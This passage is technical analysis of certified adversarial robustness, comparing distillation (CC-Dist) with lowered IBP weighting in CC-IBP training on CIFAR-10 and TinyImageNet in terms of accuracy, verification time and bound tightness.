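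The strongest evidence that distillation makes better use of the network comes from comparing it with lowering α. In the earlier experiments of De Palma and colleagues at 2/255, lowering α for CC-IBP from 0.01 to 0.003 raised standard accuracy by two points but reduced certified accuracy by 2.6. CC-Dist gains almost as much standard accuracy and also raises certified accuracy. Weaker IBP pressure alone would probably not improve both accuracies here.

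The bounds may still have loosened somewhat. De Palma estimates that verifying the CC-Dist student for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 takes about 30 hours, compared with 20 for the CC-IBP network. Across the four benchmarks, verification takes 55% to 75% longer after distillation. The share of images that withstand attack but remain uncertified also grows, for example from 3.6% to 4.7% on TinyImageNet. Standard accuracy rises by only about two percentage points, so the verifier has too few extra correctly classified images to check to explain so much extra time. The distilled networks are probably harder to verify per image, as one would expect if they had looser bounds or more unstable neurons.

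Distillation most likely helps mainly by letting training find better weights, and loosens the bounds a little as a side effect. One could check this at 2/255 by training a CC-IBP network with De Palma's published code and comparing its propagation tightness and number of unstable neurons with those of the published sample CC-Dist students.
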